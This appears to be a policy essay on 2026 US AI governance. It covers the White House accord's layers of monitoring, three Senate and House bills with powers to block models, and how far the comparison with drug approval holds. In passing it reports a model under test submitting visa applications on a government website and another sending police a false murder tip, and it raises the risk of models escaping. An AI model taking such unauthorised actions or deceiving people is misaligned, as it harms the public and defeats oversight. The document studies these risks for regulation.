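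On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

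The accord applies earlier than a test at release because it covers training, but it does not make release depend on passing a check. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring is poor, the directors should get it fixed, but the accord does not require the company to keep the model off the market until then. It also creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

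The first version of the accord had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that oversees it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December requirement for an auditor just by signing a contract.

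The Force took a stricter position on incidents in October. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, none of which the department processed. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. The Force responded that reporting and repairing such incidents "is not optional" for any AI company (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026), but it named no penalty. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) describes the statement as the Force's first "action".

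A press statement probably cannot create a legal duty, but the companies will probably comply anyway, because the same officials influence contracts, export rules and the secret testing scheme. The Force then also tried an incentive. In November it urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That could lead companies to report more incidents, but if the protection is too broad, a company could escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it quickly.

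### Three bills in Congress

Congress spent much of 2026 debating whether a federal law should replace the states' AI laws. In June, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would override state laws, impose a duty of care on developers, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two days after that report, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking them to keep strong state laws. The coalition also wanted mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

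By December the bills had moved towards the coalition's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under discussion on 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What could stop it | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
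| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal or external deployment | Failure to meet government standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Liability for unintended acts against third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without a licence | Formal licensing of advanced models |
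| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A government order | No binding federal safety standards |

SAFE is the only one of these that would clearly have applied to the models behind the Hugging Face attack, because it would require testing before internal use. Even then, an evaluator would have had to notice what was happening during training and testing. SAFE would also let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as the power to ban fully automated research.

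The value of a power to block a release depends on the standard for using it. MONITOR puts the burden on the company, which cannot sell its model without approval. Under FRONTIER, the government would have to decide that a model was dangerous enough to block, but it would have no binding standard to measure the model against, so the company would have a good chance of arguing successfully that the decision was arbitrary.

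SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other rules would start 18 months after it became law. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it will grow 27-fold in those 18 months. Any of the three bills that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will control the next Congress, which may improve the bills' prospects, but each would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. SAFE is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

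### A stronger gate, and who would run it

Amodei set out five principles for a federal law in his November essay. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also wants speed limits on AI that improves itself, including the wait of 60 to 90 days, and government powers to pace development at the frontier. The government could use these powers to block a risky training run, and so intervene much earlier than it could by banning a release. But Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

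Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, favours an industry standards body. Its main advantage is speed, because engineers from the companies know which tests have stopped working and could replace them in weeks, while an agency that has to consult the public might need a year. The accord already commits its signatories to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which such a body could build on.

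The drawback is that the companies would be writing their own rules. A company whose model narrowly failed a test would have a reason to argue that the test was too strict, and its rivals might agree because they expect to fail next. In its letter, ARI flatly opposes leaving the rules to the companies. It would probably be better for the industry body to develop the tests and for a government agency to set the required result and decide what happens to a model that fails. This would keep most of the speed while taking the final decision away from the companies selling the models.

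Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry controls its regulator or gets rules that protect it from competition. Part of this charge is hard to dismiss, because safety teams, audits and secure computer centres have large fixed costs. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Amodei also wants a law to make rivals wait longer than Anthropic has so far made itself wait.

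Revenue limits like California's resolve much of the objection about small companies. Companies below the $500 million limit are exempt from most of the duties, and for a company at the limit, the same $20 million is 4 per cent of revenue. But a limit based only on revenue would miss a small, well-funded laboratory with a very dangerous model, so some rules also need to depend on what a model can do.

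Another reply is that the proposals would restrict Anthropic too. The government could block Anthropic's training runs, and embedded evaluators would see its mistakes first. Binding rules also have support well beyond the companies that might profit from them. Consumer Reports and Common Cause, for example, signed the letter with ARI. None of this proves that Amodei's motives are pure, but a rule can be good even if it helps Anthropic commercially.

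The charge of capture applies more strongly to the accord that Sacks praised, under which each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The most useful protections against capture are an auditor the company can't choose, published criteria, and a regulator with enough expert staff to disagree with the company. The more of these Amodei's outline includes, the easier it is to defend.

### How far the comparison with medicines goes

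Medicines have been regulated both before and after release for decades. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration, usually with trials on people, that the drug works and is safe enough. After approval, the company must report any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days, and the agency can require more studies, change the warnings or withdraw its approval.

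Both controls are necessary because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000. In a trial with 3,000 patients, there is only a 26 per cent chance that the reaction will occur at least once, but if a million people take the drug, about 100 will have it. Some harms also take years to establish. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

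This much carries over to AI quite well. It supports putting the burden of proof on the company and requiring it to keep monitoring the product after approval, since a product can test well and still cause harm. Drug approval is also more open. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the classified AI reviews with areas such as drug approval, where courts and independent experts can examine decisions through some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records.

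The comparison with drugs fails after approval because a drug's molecule stays the same, while a model can gain abilities after its test when customers connect it to new tools, retrain it or find better ways to prompt it. Doctors do discover new uses for old drugs, but better instructions don't make a drug several times stronger. An approval for AI would therefore have to cover the model together with its tools and safeguards, and should lapse when any of these changes materially.

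The harms also fall on different people. Most of a drug's risk falls on patients, who have some say in whether to take it, so a regulator can weigh their possible benefit against their possible harm. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital would harm people who never agreed to the risk. A dangerous drug can be locked away until the regulator decides, while a model awaiting approval can escape, be stolen or speed up other research. A government that copied the drug approval system would miss these risks unless it also inspected training and internal use.

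Time is also a problem, because drug trials commonly take years but a model may have a successor in two months. If the regulator required an equally long study, hardly anyone would still want the model by the time it was finished, or developers would find ways to keep using the model internally. A short review would suit the industry better but find fewer problems. To make up for that, the regulator would need stronger powers after release, which would be of little use if the model's weights were already public.
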